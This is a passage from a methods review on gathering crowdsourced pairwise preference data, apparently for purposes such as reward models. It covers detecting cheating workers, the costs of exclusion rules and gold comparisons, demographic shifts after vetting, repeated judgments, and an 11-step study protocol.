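*Crowdsourcing preference tests, and how to detect cheating* (Buchholz and Latorre, 2011) provides the most direct evidence that excluding cheaters can improve preference data. It reports on 127 crowdsourced tests in which people compared computer-generated speech. Removing the cheaters improved the results. At least one type of cheating became more common over time when nobody acted on it, so checks should continue throughout a project. Workers in a pilot study may be more careful than those who join later.

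Chandler, Mueller and Paolacci (2014), in *Nonnaïveté among Amazon Mechanical Turk workers*, concluded that researchers were "overzealous" in excluding participants. If careful workers have a 95% chance of passing each of six independent checks, a study that excludes anyone who fails a check loses 26% of them. A combined score that allows some failures avoids much of this loss. Setting the exclusion rule before seeing the choices prevents researchers from dropping workers until they get the result they want.

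Exclusions can change who is in the sample. Hispanic workers made up 15.2% of the ordinary MTurk population but 10.3% of the approved group in Hauser and colleagues' study, and the share of Black workers fell from 11.8% to 9.1%. Ages and incomes were similar, and Hauser and colleagues describe the approved workers as a good match for the MTurk population. Some of the excluded workers may have given false information about themselves, so the figures don't prove that vetting was unfair to real Hispanic and Black workers. The change still matters for preference data if these groups choose differently. Researchers should compare the sample's make-up and the main results before and after exclusion.

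Gold comparisons chosen because most workers agree on the answer can screen out honest workers who hold a minority preference. Suppose 90% of workers choose A in each of five gold comparisons, and the requester requires at least four answers that match the majority. If every worker has an independent 10% chance of choosing B each time, 92% pass. If the same 10% of workers prefer B every time, they all fail, and the remaining workers appear unanimous. Gold comparisons should therefore test whether workers can read and understand the options, and should not involve values or style.

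Dropping contested pairs instead of workers causes a similar problem. For a benchmark of reward models, *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of the samples because the annotators could not agree on the better output. This is sensible if disagreement means the instructions were unclear, but a model can then score well without being tested on the questions that divide people.

Requesters can exclude an answer and still pay for it. Xu and Malkin paid all workers, even those they suspected of answering carelessly. If a requester pays all workers and discards 30% of the answers, each usable answer costs 1.43 times as much. Paying for bad work also made MTurk's approval rate a poor guide to the quality of a worker's answers. One solution was to pay careless workers but keep them out of later tasks by giving workers private scores and setting a minimum. This spared workers a public rejection for an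 honest mistake, but it didn't warn other requesters about careless workers.

### Several judgments per pair

Asking several people about each pair reduces the effect of random answers without excluding anyone. If random answers lower the better option's expected share of votes from 80% to 71%, the majority of five votes still favours that option 85% of the time. The four extra votes cost as much as asking one person about each of four more pairs.

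Extra votes do not correct mistakes that people share. If careless habits reduce the better option's share of votes to 42%, the majority of five workers will pick it only 35% of the time. Requesters should keep the individual votes, since using only the majority choices lowered accuracy in the reading test by Chen and colleagues. A reasonable compromise is to collect several judgments on a sample of pairs to measure disagreement and spend the rest of the budget on new pairs. The best split depends on the purpose of the data, and little direct evidence exists for preferences.

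### A protocol for pairwise studies

These steps also apply to MTurk's successors. The ratings in the last column refer to evidence about pairwise preferences, which is often weaker than the evidence about surveys.

| Step | Basis | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the exclusion rule before collecting choices. | Chandler and colleagues found that researchers excluded too many people. | Thin: no test of the rule itself |
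| 2. Recruit from a platform or list that tests its workers, and do not rely on approval rates. | Hauser and colleagues and Douglas and colleagues found better data from vetted workers. | Good for surveys, indirect for choices |
| 3. Pay properly, including for practice. | Employers with good reputations recruited faster. | Thin for quality |
| 4. Start with practice pairs and ask workers what they took the question to mean. | Ghafouri and colleagues explain why consistency cannot reveal different interpretations. | Thin |
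| 5. Randomise and record the sides. | The arithmetic is clear, and position bias varied between studies. | Strong |
| 6. Include ten gold comparisons per worker and require eight correct answers. | This removes about 95% of random responders. Tamuz and colleagues found gold comparisons effective. | Good arithmetic, few field figures |
| 7. Repeat about five easy pairs with the sides swapped, far apart. | This exposes workers who always click one side. | Good arithmetic, few field tests |
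| 8. Ask workers not to use AI, include a short written question, record pasting, and ask afterwards about AI use. | Xu and Malkin and Wang and colleagues found useful signs in people's behaviour. | Promising for surveys, untested for choices |
| 9. Limit each worker's daily and total contribution. | Tamuz and colleagues traced most bad answers to a few people. | Thin |
| 10. Pay everyone who finishes, apply the rule, and compare results and groups before and after. | Vetting changed the shares of some groups on MTurk. | Thin |
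| 11. Release every vote with a random worker code, the side shown and the results of the checks. | The *Car Preference Dataset* lets later users choose their own cut-off. | Good in principle |

The worker codes in step 11 should be new codes, not MTurk's worker IDs. Huang and colleagues warn that those IDs could lead to a person's Amazon profile, including their name, photograph and product reviews.
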